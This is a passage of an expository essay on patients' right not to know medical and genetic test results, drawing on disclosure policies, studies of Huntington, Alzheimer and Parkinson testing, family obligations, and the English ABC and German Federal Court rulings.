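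Categories work much less well once a result exists. A doctor who asks "Would you like to hear about a cancer risk?" may give the result away. Some clinicians recommend opening conversations about prognosis with a vaguer question, "How much do you want to know?" But Lindberg observes that patients may find this hard to answer because the answer depends on the kind of information, which they don't yet know. So they can't make an informed choice.

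Other clinics rely on a default. Berkman favours telling patients by default, so the clinic only has to explain beforehand which findings the laboratory will report, and doesn't have to ask patients anything later. If the default is silence, nobody learns anything unwanted, but people who would have wanted a warning don't get one.

Fear of blame makes institutions more likely to disclose findings. Hofmann describes an argument that a court would be unlikely to punish someone for giving a patient life-saving information against her wishes, but might well sympathise with a patient who fell ill and said she would never have refused the information had she known what was at stake. *Patients’ right not to know genetic screening results presents ethical challenges* (2014) reports that some research ethics boards require researchers to disclose immediately treatable or preventable findings whatever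 the participant wants. Consent forms for studies under such a rule should state it, because a box for declining all findings would be misleading.

### The American College's list

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics made disclosure the default in 2013, when it asked laboratories to check 56 genes for mutations that cause 24 disorders, including the BRCA2 cancers. Geneticists call the results of such a deliberate search secondary findings. Patients could not decline these findings and still have the sequencing, which was hard on those who needed it to diagnose a rare disease.

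Kelly Ormond, a genetic counsellor on the College's committee, explained its choices in a radio interview carried by WMUK (2013). Doctors could monitor and treat everything on the list, which covered hereditary cancers, heart and blood-vessel conditions and dangerous reactions to anaesthetics. The committee left out Huntington disease, Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric illness because whether people would want that information is very personal. It evidently assumed that preferences about treatable diseases varied less, or mattered less. According to another part of the interview, carried by WGCU (2013), the committee held that patients still had to consent, meaning that they had to know beforehand that they might receive such results.

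The committee went further in its published reasons, which Hofmann quotes. It held that clinicians and laboratory staff have "a fiduciary duty to prevent harm" by warning patients and their families, and that this duty "supersedes concerns about autonomy". It also applied the policy to children, partly for their parents' sake. If a child carries a BRCA2 variant, one parent usually does too, and the committee thought withholding the finding would put the child's right not to know above the parent's chance to discover a life-threatening risk.

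The committee also admitted that it lacked enough evidence about benefits, risks and costs to support its recommendations, and had relied largely on its members' clinical judgement. That is a serious weakness in a policy that overrides patients for their own good. The committee had too little data on how often carriers fall ill, and carriers whom a laboratory finds by chance may have a lower risk than those from families with a long history of the disease. The legal scholar Susan Wolf, another guest in the interview, had already published a report defending patients' right to decline.

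In 2014 the College changed its position and recommended that patients be able to opt out. Its formal statement the following year lets them decline the analysis itself, which protects them as much as destroying the result does under the German Act. But they must accept or decline the whole list, because the College thought it unworkable to counsel patients on every gene. It has kept the opt-out since then and lengthened the list, which reached 84 genes in the 2025 version. Patients still can't choose to hear about bowel cancer but not about a heart condition.

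### Iceland's BRCA2 carriers

The American policy covers patients, not research participants like the woman in the heart study. Iceland had to decide what to do about people in her position nationwide. Most Icelandic BRCA2 carriers have the same variant, inherited from a common ancestor. The Reykjavik company deCODE genetics, which had collected DNA from a large part of the population for research, could identify carriers in its data. Using family trees, it could also infer the status of some people who had never given a sample.

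The company's founder, Kári Stefánsson, estimated that there were about 2,000 carriers and argued publicly that the country was letting people die of preventable cancers by not warning them. But people had given their DNA for research without agreeing to receive results, and Iceland had ratified the Oviedo Convention, which protects the wish not to know.

The authorities did not let deCODE approach carriers unasked, so in 2018 the company opened a website where Icelanders could ask whether they carried the variant. Tens of thousands did. Since the invitation was open to everyone, nobody could infer anything from it. But people are more likely to ask if they already suspect something. A carrier who knows of no cancer in her family has little reason to visit the site, though she may have as much to gain as anyone.

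Laurie's factors would probably have favoured contacting her, so in this respect Iceland protected ignorance more strictly than he would have. A letter asking every adult whether they wanted to know would have reached more carriers without singling them out, but the country would still have had to decide what to do about those who never answered.

### A refusal that has to last

A patient who opts out of the College's list makes one decision about one set of results, whereas Martha, the dialysis patient in Lindberg's scenario, is refusing information about an illness that keeps getting worse. After five years of dialysis, she is in severe pain, is losing weight, and keeps returning to hospital with infections. She leaves every decision to the staff, telling them, "You decide what to do!"

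At first the team can mostly do as she asks. But she may refuse strong painkillers that would help her because she fears addiction, which would hardly matter to her if she knew how little time she had. The team could treat her next infection at home instead of sending her to the emergency department. She could stop dialysis and spend the time with her family or at the summer house she no longer visits. She could also choose where to die. The team can't properly explain any of these options without telling her something about her prognosis.

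Lindberg considers asking Martha hypothetical questions about what she would want if her condition changed. Even asking would reveal something to her, and her answers would depend on a mistaken idea of how long she has to live. Steering her gently towards good decisions has much the same drawbacks. Everyone who treats her also has to keep quiet, so staff can't speak freely to each other in front of her and may end up lying about why she is getting weaker. If they inform her sons, the sons must either keep up the pretence or tell her themselves.

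Martha may also change her mind. The staff can't find out without asking, and if they ask too often, she may give in because she is tired of being asked. Asking whenever she gets worse may alarm her. A clinic could reduce this danger by asking all its dialysis patients at regular intervals how much they want to know, whatever their condition.

That would still not tell the team what to do about the dialysis. Lindberg concludes that honouring Martha's refusal is not straightforward, even as a principle that other considerations can outweigh. This seems too pessimistic about the smaller decisions, because "You decide" gives the team some authority to choose between painkillers. But it does not plausibly authorise them to stop dialysis, which keeps her alive, without telling her. They can continue it without discussing it further, and Lindberg expects that they might wait for her to deteriorate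 more to be sure that it is futile. By refusing to discuss her prognosis, Martha may therefore get more dialysis than she would have chosen.

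## What people choose to know, and what knowing does to them

Arguments about the right not to know usually rely on the claims that many people, like Martha, would rather not hear certain things about their health, and that being told anyway would harm them. These claims need separate evidence, because people may decline information that would never have hurt them, or eagerly ask for a result that makes them miserable.

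### How many people take the Huntington test

Most adults in the UK who have a parent with Huntington disease have not taken the predictive test. *22 years of Predictive Testing* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) estimates that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014, based on anonymous records of 9,407 tests collected from the 23 British centres that offer them.

The number of tests is fairly reliable, but the number of people at risk is an estimate, because the UK has no complete register of affected families. Baig and colleagues started with the share of adults who have the disease, about 12.3 in 100,000. They multiplied it by 4.2, because an Australian team had found 4.2 people at 50% risk for every patient, and then added those who became eligible during the 21 years. That makes roughly 48,000 people, of whom about 8,400 took the test. Under other plausible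 assumptions, uptake ranges from 14% to 27%. A Slovenian team reported 44.7%, but it counted only the at-risk people it could find in registers and medical records.

Not all of the more than 80% of people at risk who go untested have exercised a right not to know. Some have never heard that a relative has the disease. Others can't easily travel to a clinic or take time off work for several counselling appointments. Baig and colleagues could only suggest reasons, because they had no data on why people stayed away. *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 primer for hospital doctors, says people hold back "principally because of the lack of a disease-modifying treatment", which is plausible but more definite than the British data allow. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) reports that people who decide against the test worry about the effect on their children,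 fear a bad result or simply do not want to know.

Those who take the test mostly want to end the uncertainty. Of 4,743 people whose reasons British clinics recorded, 70.5% mentioned this, while only 23% mentioned decisions about having children. But those who learn they are carriers still do not know when their symptoms will begin or how quickly they will get worse, as *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* (2025) points out.

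### What untested people believe about their risk

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) has much better data on people who avoid testing. It draws on a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with Huntington disease and had not been tested for the mutation when they joined. About every nine months, for up to ten years, participants answered questions about their lives and estimated how likely they were to carry the mutation. An investigator also examined them for early signs of the disease, without telling them the conclusion. About 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% did so before showing any signs.

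Participants with few signs of Huntington disease put their own risk at about 40% on average, not far below the true 50%. But as signs accumulated and the true probability approached 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. Among untested people whom the investigators were at least 99% sure had the disease, 11% said there was no chance that they carried the mutation. The disease can impair thinking, which might explain some of this optimism, but Oster and colleagues found the same optimism in people whose signs were still mild.

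Untested people also lived as if they were healthy. Participants who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not. Untested participants retired at the same rate as those without the mutation, though one would expect their rate to fall between the two.

This finding weakens one defence of ignorance, the claim that someone who knows her odds loses little by not learning the result. Davies and Savulescu's Joe can plan around his 50% risk without taking the test, but many people in his position apparently do not. They still could, however, and the study recorded life events rather crudely.

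Oster and colleagues nevertheless argue that avoiding the test need not be a mistake. In their model, people get some of their happiness from looking forward to the future, and while they are untested they can go on believing that they are healthy. A test takes that belief away from carriers, but it lets them plan properly. For someone who would otherwise live as if she were healthy, the value of testing is

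p × (Ω − δ) − C

where p is her probability of carrying the mutation, Ω is what she loses if she plans for a healthy life and then falls ill, δ is the weight she gives to looking forward, and C is the cost of the test. The model sets the value of good health at 1. Suppose p is 0.5 and Ω is 0.4. If δ is 0.3, the test is worth 0.05 before costs, so a few inconvenient appointments could put her off. If δ is 0.5, the test is worth −0.05, and she should refuse it even if it is free. For people with a low δ, the test becomes more valuable as p rises, which fits the finding that participants were more likely to take it once signs appeared.

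If the model is right, people who refuse relevant information can be making the best choice by their own standards, whereas Ost thought any such refusal was irrational. But in the model, a comforting false belief counts as a benefit, which Ost would be unlikely to accept.

Genetic testing is more common for diseases that doctors can do something about. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates of around 60% among people with a family history of breast and ovarian cancer, and 40% for colon cancer. They also note that people are much more interested in genetic tests when asked about them hypothetically than when they can actually have one.

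### Deliberate ignorance in Germany and Spain

In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) define deliberate ignorance as choosing not to know the answer to a question that matters to you, even when the answer is free. Interviewers visited 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population by age, sex and region, and asked whether they would want to know each of ten things about their lives.

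In the German sample, 87.7% would not want to know when they will die, and 89.5% would not want to know when their partner will die. If they were newly married, 86.5% would not want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. Many people would also decline pleasant or neutral information. For example, 40.3% would not want to learn a baby's sex before birth. Only about 1% wanted to know everything. The Spanish answers were similar.

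Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain this by anticipated regret. People prefer not to know when they expect to regret hearing the worst news more than they would regret missing good news. The theory predicts that cautious people will decline to know more often. Those who preferred a sure sum of money to a gamble did decline more often, but only by about four percentage points.

Nearly everyone in the survey preferred not to know something, so it is hard to treat that wish as a sign of confusion or weakness. The survey is a poor guide to how many patients would refuse a medical result, because the researchers deliberately left out medical tests and nobody could really have told the participants when they would die. The researchers report that typically 10% to 30% of people refused medical tests in earlier studies. For example, they say that about 10% of Canadians with a family history of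 Huntington disease declined a predictive test. This can't be the share of everyone at risk, because Baig and colleagues list a Canadian study in which only 18% had taken the test. The lower refusal rates probably come from people who had already approached a clinic or joined a study.

### Patients who see their results online

Surveys of hospital patients seem to suggest the opposite. A US federal rule that took effect in April 2021 led most hospitals to release test results online as soon as they are ready, often before a doctor has seen them. Hospitals had previously held some results back, including those of HIV and Huntington tests.

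Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 people who used the online portals of four American medical centres. They found that 95.7% wanted their results immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Among people whose latest results were not normal, 95.3% said the same. But 16.5% of this group had felt more worried after looking, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results.

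Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, surveyed 13,898 patients at one of these centres and used hospital records to confirm that they had looked at their results. Only 4.6% felt more anxious afterwards. Next time, 88.3% planned to look at once, and 5.6% planned to wait until they had spoken to a clinician. About four in five of those who felt more anxious still planned to look at once. Increased anxiety was associated with tests that might diagnose cancer, but not with abnormal results in general.

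In both surveys, fewer than one in five people invited replied, and people who dislike getting results online may have been less likely to answer. *Patients’ choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results* (Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues, 2023) avoided part of this problem by studying real choices. A Dutch hospital let patients choose how long its portal should wait before showing them their results, with "never" as an option. Of 4,592 patients, 0.4% chose "never" for blood and urine tests and 0.7% for scans and tissue samples. About a fifth chose to wait a week for their blood and urine results when they could have had them after a day.

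Even patients who chose "never" were only keeping results off the portal, and would presumably still hear them from their doctor. They had also agreed to the tests, usually because they wanted an answer. Only 2.7% of the results that patients in the four-centre survey had looked at were genetic. The portal studies therefore strongly support a right to know, and letting patients see results before a doctor calls, but they provide very little evidence about people who receive findings they never sought.

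Hospitals seem to rarely ask patients whether they want to see test results before a clinician discusses them. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analysed a national survey of 6,045 Americans with recent test results. While 58% had seen results online before hearing from a clinician, only 28% remembered anyone giving them a choice about it. According to the review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (2026), some patients who like immediate access would still want a person to tell them about anything serious first, which a hospital could easily offer.

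### Whether bad news does lasting harm

The main alternative to basing the right not to know on autonomy or privacy is to base it on preventing harm. On this view, doctors should not force unwelcome health information on anyone, because it can cause anxiety, depression or worse, and doctors should not harm their patients. When testing for Huntington's disease began, many doctors feared that a positive result would drive people to suicide.

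The early results were reassuring. In *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (1992), Wiggins and colleagues followed 135 Canadians for a year. The 37 people who learned that they probably carried the mutation were no more distressed than before the test, and slightly less distressed by the end of the year. They were also less depressed than the 40 people who had either received an uninformative result or decided against testing. Some people seem to find uncertainty harder to live with than bad news.

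Serious harm after a Huntington test was rare. Almqvist and colleagues (1999) asked testing centres around the world about suicides, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions after testing, and counted 44 cases among 4,527 people (about 1%), including five suicides. All five people who died already had signs of the disease, so the test result may not have been the main cause. But 11 of the 13 people without symptoms who had a crisis in the first year had received an unfavourable result.

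Alzheimer's disease allows a better experiment because its best-known genetic marker, the ε4 variant of the APOE gene, raises a person's risk without making the disease certain. One copy raises the risk roughly threefold, and two copies raise it much more. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked not to learn his APOE result.

*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green et al., 2009) reports the REVEAL trial, in which researchers tested 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's and chose at random who would learn their result. A year later, the people who had been told were on average no more anxious or depressed than those who had not. People with the ε4 variant reported slightly more distress about the test itself than people without it. Because disclosure was random, the trial can separate its effect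 from differences between the two groups, which the Canadian study could not do.

Telling people the results of brain scans for amyloid has had similar effects. Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, often many years before symptoms appear. Burns and colleagues (2017) told 97 healthy older people whether their scans showed raised levels and followed them for six months. The 27 with raised levels became slightly more anxious at first, but this did not last. Grill and colleagues (2020) studied 1,705 people who had volunteered for a prevention trial. They found no increase in depression or anxiety among those with raised amyloid in the first few days after learning their results, though these people did worry more about Alzheimer's disease.

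Doctors seem to have become comfortable with telling patients their results. *Ethical Implications of Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals through Artificial Intelligence* (Ursin, Timmermann and Steger, 2021) cites a survey of German hospitals in which 81% of physicians accepted that patients have a right not to know their biomarker status. Yet 75% always communicated the results of predictive tests, and 10% did so only on request.

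### Effects that questionnaires about distress miss

Learning a prediction about their health can leave a person worse off even if it doesn't upset them. In the UK, for instance, an insurer may ask for the result of a predictive Huntington's test from anyone who wants more than £500,000 of cover. Ursin and colleagues list further fears about Alzheimer's predictions, including stigma, discrimination at work and losing a driving licence.

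Knowing a result may also change how people perform. Lineweaver and colleagues (2014) gave memory tests to 144 healthy older adults, about half of whom knew their APOE genotype. Among those with the ε4 variant, people who knew they had it judged their own memories more harshly than those who did not know, and did worse on a test of verbal memory. The study did not randomly assign people to learn their genotype, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

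Turnwald and colleagues (2019) separated the effects of learning a genetic result from the effects of the gene itself by giving some people false results. *Learning One's Genetic Risk Changes Physiology Independent of Actual Genetic Risk* describes two experiments. In the first, 116 people gave a DNA sample and ran on a treadmill. At a later session, the researchers told each of them, at random, that they had either a gene variant that makes exercise harder or one that protects against this, before they ran again. Those told they had the harmful variant gave up sooner and their lungs worked less efficiently, whichever variant they really had. In the second experiment, 107 people ate the same meal before and after hearing about a gene that affects appetite. Those told they had the protective variant felt fuller and produced more of a hormone that signals fullness. Some of these effects were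 larger than the effects of the genes themselves.

The experiments were short, and the researchers told everyone the truth soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether such effects last or whether they influence serious disease. Good news also had a beneficial effect. But the results mean that the argument from harm need not depend on distress, because a mistaken risk estimate could make some people slightly more like the patients it wrongly predicts they will become.

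### The people these studies leave out

Nearly everyone in the follow-up studies wanted to know, or was at least willing to. The Canadians had come to a testing programme, and the volunteers for the prevention trial had to learn their scan results to take part. The REVEAL trial randomised only people who had agreed that they might be told their genotype. Only about a quarter of the people its recruiters contacted, who had a family history of Alzheimer's disease, were interested, according to an analysis by Roberts and colleagues (2004) cited by Oster and colleagues. The trial therefore measured the effect of disclosure on the minority who were open to it.

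The testing process narrows the group further. Under the guidelines for Huntington testing, as Ursin and colleagues summarise them, everyone receives counselling, and the clinic should delay the test if there is evidence that the result would cause psychological or social harm. The REVEAL researchers excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. These precautions are sensible, but they remove many of the people most likely to react badly. Some others drop out of the studies later. Timman and colleagues (2004) followed Dutch participants for seven to ten years after a Huntington test and found that those who dropped out had been more distressed before the test than those who stayed. They concluded that earlier studies had underestimated the harm.

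Researchers know least about the people who refuse testing. According to *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease*, studies of wellbeing have largely ignored people who choose not to take the test, partly because they have little contact with health services. Testing a random half of them and telling them the results could show how knowing affects them, but no ethics committee should allow it. They might cope badly, as many of them expect, or about as well as everyone else, since people often overestimate how long bad news will upset them.

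### What people with Parkinson disease want from AI

Researchers hoping to predict disease from everyday data have begun to ask patients for their views. For *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease*, Luckhaus, Scott Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 members of a panel of 14 people with Parkinson disease from six European countries in early 2024, and held two focus groups, with four and five members. The panel was advising a project that planned three AI tools: one to estimate a person's risk of developing Parkinson disease, one to predict how the disease will progress, and one to predict how a patient will respond to medication. None of the tools existed yet, and the researchers asked the focus groups to assume they would work perfectly.

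The members saw the medication tool as the least ethically complicated of the three. Its predictions could help them and their doctors choose drugs and doses. Many also wanted a prognosis, for example to decide when to retire, though one woman thought it might be good that nobody could tell her how she would be in ten years. They wanted information they could act on, and several wanted to see their own data before their doctors did. But they thought a trained professional should deliver any diagnosis or risk score, never an app. These two wishes conflict because a patient who sees her data first may find bad news in it before anyone has prepared her.

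The risk tool troubled them most. It would give people who felt well frightening news about an incurable disease. One woman recalled her doctor apologising for being blunt and explaining that she had seemed so calm. She told the group, "I’m totally calm until somebody tells me I have a life-changing disease". Members also worried about insurance and jobs. A few thought an early warning might encourage people to exercise, and some suggested giving the score only to doctors, who could then monitor relatives of patients with an inherited form. That would spare the relatives the news, but their doctors would then know something about them that they did not. Another member wondered whether AI could predict how a person would react to a risk score before anyone disclosed it.

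The panel was small, and its members were unusually well informed and keen on technology, so it can't show how common any of these views is. A more basic limitation for risk prediction is that everyone on it already had the disease and had lived with the diagnosis for nine years on average. When a member says that he would have liked to know sooner, he is imagining a warning that turned out to be right. Many people who are only at risk would get a high score and never fall ill, and the panel included none of them. Its members have also had time to come to terms with their illness, unlike a healthy person opening an app. One member pointed out that plenty of people with Parkinson disease have no interest in their own prognosis, and asked why people who are not yet ill would want one.

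Luckhaus and colleagues also describe a problem that Karagianis raised in 2022 about people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson disease. Even if these patients choose not to hear their risk scores, they must understand why doctors want to monitor them before they can consent, and the explanation reveals that their risk is already raised.

### What remains of the argument from harm

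In these studies, most people who asked for genetic results coped with them when they had counselling, even when the news was very bad, and some felt better for knowing. This is strong evidence against doctors withholding results from patients who want them, and it suggests that the World Medical Association's exception for dangerous news should rarely apply.

The case for withholding results from people who decline them is harder to judge, because an average can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose 1,000 people hear a result, and 950 become one point less distressed on some scale while 50 become 19 points more distressed. The average change is zero, even though 50 people are much worse off. A patient who says she would be one of the 50 may be wrong, but she knows things about herself that her doctor can't learn from the average.

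Harm can also count in favour of disclosure. The woman in the heart study who carries a BRCA2 variant might be upset for months if a researcher told her, but without that knowledge she might die of a preventable cancer. For a finding like hers, an argument for silence based only on harm will usually fail. With Huntington disease, disclosure offers much less benefit to weigh against the distress.

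However, someone who has refused to learn a result has more at stake than whether it would harm them. Suppose a doctor tells the woman from the Huntington family her result against her wishes, and a year later she is no sadder than before. It is good that she recovered, but the doctor still made a decision that was hers to make.

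## When relatives or the public need a person to know

If the woman from the Huntington family wants children, her decision not to hear her result affects her partner and any child they have.

Refusing to know can also burden other people. Lynch syndrome is an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, and a man who won't take the test for it leaves his children unsure whether they need one. A patient who does not want to know their HIV status may infect a partner. If someone refuses to hear about their risk of a preventable cancer and later develops it, a public health service may pay far more to treat it than it would have paid to catch it early.

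Anyone who wants to tell someone a result against their wishes has to show that the person's knowing would prevent harm to others. This is easiest to show with HIV, because the partner's safety depends on what the patient does. It is harder with Lynch syndrome, because a father's children can take the test themselves, whatever he decides.

### Whether family ties create a duty to know

Besides her argument from autonomy, Rhodes appeals to Aristotle's view that we owe something to everybody, and more to relatives and friends than to strangers. In the examples in her 1998 article, Tom owes it to people in general to join a population study. Dick owes his relative Martha a blood sample because she needs it for a study tracing a gene through the family. Harry ought to find out about his own genes because he means to have children with Sally.

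Tom and Dick may have a duty to help without having a duty to know. Researchers can use Tom's DNA without telling him anything, and a laboratory can compare Dick's blood with Martha's and report only to her.

Even Dick's duty to help is doubtful. Martha would benefit from his sample, but he does not harm her by refusing it, and in Rhodes's example she could get her answer by a more expensive route. If a possible benefit to a relative were enough to create a duty, anyone with relatives would have to take every available genetic test. A duty to know needs a stronger basis, such as preventing a person's own actions from putting somebody else at serious risk. Harry's case comes closer to this, but he could also avoid the risk by not having children. If the disease is Huntington's, he and Sally could use exclusion testing, in which a clinic selects embryos that did not inherit the relevant stretch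 of DNA from the affected grandparent, without finding out whether Harry is a carrier.

Many families nevertheless treat testing as a duty. Cowley (2016), in *What can we Learn from Patients’ Ethical Thinking*, interviewed 15 members of a family in the north of England, one of the first in the world in which geneticists identified Lynch syndrome. All 15 had taken the test, which most likely made them less sympathetic to the eight known relatives who had refused it. Those eight also declined to take part in the study. The interviewees called people who refused the test "ostriches", and some thought them selfish or cowardly, but the interviewees also defended everyone's right to choose.

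One of them, Diane, was annoyed that her parent had declined testing. A negative result for the parent would have spared Diane a test. She was still able to take one herself, and learned that she did not have the mutation. Another interviewee's parent took the test for the family's sake but asked not to hear the result, so the relatives got the information they needed. Cowley worries that a counsellor who arranges this may be helping the family pressure a reluctant person.

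*Irresponsible Not to Share Such Important Information* (2025) reports that patients in Singapore also raised responsibility unprompted. They felt that not telling their relatives about a genetic risk would be a moral failure. A duty to tell relatives is easier to defend than a duty to be tested, because someone who already knows of a risk can disclose it without learning anything new about themselves.

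### An obligation to know and a right not to be told

Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that patients can have an obligation to know about their health because their ignorance can cost the public money. In a liberal society people may live as they like, but someone who can pursue the same goal in two ways ought, within reason, to choose the one that burdens others less. A patient who refuses information may become sicker and need more expensive treatment, which taxpayers fund in a public health service. If she could have foreseen this and had no good reason to refuse, she has failed to meet an obligation to them.

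The obligation is fairly narrow. It covers only conditions that doctors can treat or mitigate, so it does not apply to Huntington disease. Patients do not have to minimize their costs, and avoiding a serious harm to themselves may be a good enough reason to refuse. A patient who knows nothing about her health can't foresee what her ignorance will cost, so she has no obligation to know until she already knows a little. Davies finds this "almost paradoxical", and suggests that doctors remind patients in general terms that refusing information can be risky.

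Rhodes holds that anyone with an obligation to seek a genetic fact has no right to remain ignorant of it. Davies replies that the obligation concerns what the patient should do, while the right limits what medical professionals may tell her. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people can have a "right to do wrong", meaning that it may be wrong to do something and also wrong for others to prevent it. Suppose a doctor discovers that a man is infertile, and the man plans to hide this from his wife, who wants children, to avoid paying for IVF. He is wronging her, but his doctor should still respect his privacy.

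The right is an institutional rule, so it does not bind everyone. A father who tells his daughter about his own diagnosis does not violate it, even though she learns something about herself. Doctors need the rule because they can rarely tell whether a patient's reasons are good, and it is not their job to enforce all of their patients' moral obligations. Patients also have a claim on people with institutional power over them to respect their wishes about how they are treated. A doctor may still explain the possible consequences of not knowing. Davies allows exceptions to prevent serious harm to others, and accepts that some level of burden might justify forcing the information on a patient.

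This argument is harder to defend when the avoidable cost is high. Suppose a man's mother has Lynch syndrome, and he gives blood for the test but tells the hospital that he does not want the result. The test shows that he is a carrier. He also refuses colonoscopies, only because he dislikes hospitals. At 45 he develops an advanced cancer, and treating it costs the public £150,000 more than regular colonoscopies would have. He knew that his risk was 50% and that doctors could reduce it, so on Davies's account he acted wrongly.

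That does not mean his doctor should have told him. Telling him would have saved money only if he had then agreed to the colonoscopies, and he had already refused them knowing that he might well be a carrier. The doctor could keep offering them without mentioning the result, since they make sense for anyone at 50% risk. Public health services also treat smokers and mountaineers without first forcing them to be prudent. Davies's argument therefore holds up well when the cost is money and many taxpayers share it. The man's right not to know would be much harder to defend if his ignorance endangered one particular person's life.

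### When telling one relative informs another

A relative may also have an interest in not knowing. If a woman whose grandfather had Huntington disease tests positive, her parent on that side of the family almost certainly carries the mutation too, even if that parent has always refused the test. Diane thought her parent was annoyed with her and her siblings for getting tested, and a positive result for any of them would have had the same implication for the parent. A clinic can't fairly refuse to give the daughter her own result for this reason. It can only discuss with her beforehand who else would learn something from the result, and whether she could keep it from them.

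Phillips, Van Steijvoort and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic findings with familial implications*, report that most patients intend to tell relatives about a shared risk but that many never do, often because they don't know how to begin. Few object to telling them. Some writers argue that a warning does not violate a relative's right not to know, because the relative can still refuse the test. This argument is persuasive for a treatable cancer, but a person who had no idea that Huntington disease ran in her family learns from the warning that her risk is 50%, and refusing the test will not restore her peace of mind.

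Michael Parker and Anneke Lucassen would make sharing genetic information with relatives the default. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* (2017) explains that they compare this information to a joint bank account, which relatives may consult unless this would seriously harm the patient. Many doctors seem to agree when the disease is treatable. In a Slovenian survey described in *Health-care professionals' responsibility to patients' relatives in genetic medicine*, 73.9% of 271 family doctors would tell a 30-year-old patient about an inherited heart condition that his brother refused to disclose. But the joint-account model is designed for relatives who want access, and it gives no guidance about those who would rather not know.

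### The English ruling

The English High Court considered whether doctors must warn a patient's relative in *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George’s Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020) sets out the facts. The claimant's father killed her mother in 2007 and was sent to a secure hospital after his conviction for manslaughter. By July 2009 his doctors thought that he probably had Huntington disease, but he would not let them tell his two daughters. The claimant, whom the court called ABC, became pregnant that month. A test confirmed his disease in November. She gave birth the following April, learned of his diagnosis in August, and tested positive in 2013.

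ABC sued three NHS trusts, arguing that if she had been warned in time, she would have taken the test and ended the pregnancy. Mrs Justice Yip held that the trust treating her father had a duty to balance her interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality and the public interest in maintaining medical confidentiality. According to the HKU Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and others*, the trust also had to act on the result of that balancing.

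The duty depended on the trust's close relationship with ABC. She attended family therapy there, the staff knew how vulnerable she was, and her father's psychiatrist had foreseen that silence might harm her. The genetics specialists had no such relationship with her and owed her no duty, so Phillips and colleagues go too far when they say the case binds genetics professionals generally. But Yip refused to limit the duty to genetic information. In *After ABC v St George's*, Mitchell (2020) points out that it could apply to a GP who treats several members of a family, and that professional guidance already asks doctors to do this balancing even without a close relationship.

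ABC still lost. The expert witnesses disagreed about whether the staff should have told her. Guidelines for psychiatrists allowed them to break a confidence only if they were certain it was in the public interest, while the General Medical Council's guidelines supported doing so to prevent death or serious harm. Yip concluded that a responsible body of medical opinion supported silence, and that ABC would probably not have ended her pregnancy if told. When ABC learned of the diagnosis, her sister was in early pregnancy, and ABC did not want her to know. The clinicians kept quiet, and the sister, who later tested negative, found out only after giving birth. Yip thought it "unduly harsh" to make the trust pay for the same decision that ABC had made about her own sister.

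The trusts had argued that relatives may not want such information, or may suffer from hearing it. Yip replied that this issue did not arise on the facts. Citing *Montgomery*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, she added that doctors may no longer withhold information from their own patients for the patients' own good. But the court also accepted in that case that a patient may decide not to hear about risks. Doctors who know that a relative does not want the information can therefore reasonably weigh this when deciding whether to tell them, and nothing in Yip's reasoning prevents this.

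### The German ruling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had considered the opposite complaint on 20 May 2014, from a woman who objected to being told that her former husband had Huntington disease. Thissen reports in *Arzt haftet nicht für psychische Folgen der Diagnosemitteilung* that a senior psychiatrist diagnosed him in 2011 and, with his permission, informed her. Their two children were still minors. She became depressed and sued the doctor.

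An appeal court in Koblenz held the doctor liable, but the Federal Court rejected the mother's claim. According to Hebecker and Lutzi (2015), in *Haftung des Arztes für Depressionen der Mutter*, the court reasoned that any parent may learn that their children could have inherited a disease, and that the doctor did not have to compensate her for this general risk of life. The father also meant to be open about his illness, so she could have found out at any time. The Genetic Diagnostics Act did not forbid the doctor to tell her once the father had consented.

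For the first time, the court expressly recognised a right not to know one's own genetic make-up, as part of the general right of personality that German courts derive from the constitution. The right did not help the mother, because the news concerned her children's genes and only they could sue over it. Hebecker and Lutzi accept the outcome but would have preferred the court to examine how the doctor broke the news, since doctors have a duty to break such news considerately.

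The court also doubted whether a mere hint that someone may carry a hereditary disease infringes the right, because people can't freely decide to stay ignorant unless they know there is something to find out. The difficulty is real, but the court underestimated the effect a hint can have. According to the mother, her 16-year-old son dropped out of school and felt that any effort was pointless. German law made it doubtful that he could consent to a test at that age, so he could not easily end the uncertainty. He later tested negative, but she still found it very hard to restore his confidence.

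### When others' interests justify an override

National rules on warning relatives differ widely. Phillips and colleagues report that French law requires patients to inform their relatives, either directly or through a doctor. Australia lets some health professionals tell relatives without the patient's consent, the main American privacy rule does not allow this, and Belgium has no specific rule. In Germany, when a disease is preventable or treatable, the doctor must advise the patient to recommend genetic counselling to relatives, so the patient contacts them rather than the doctor.

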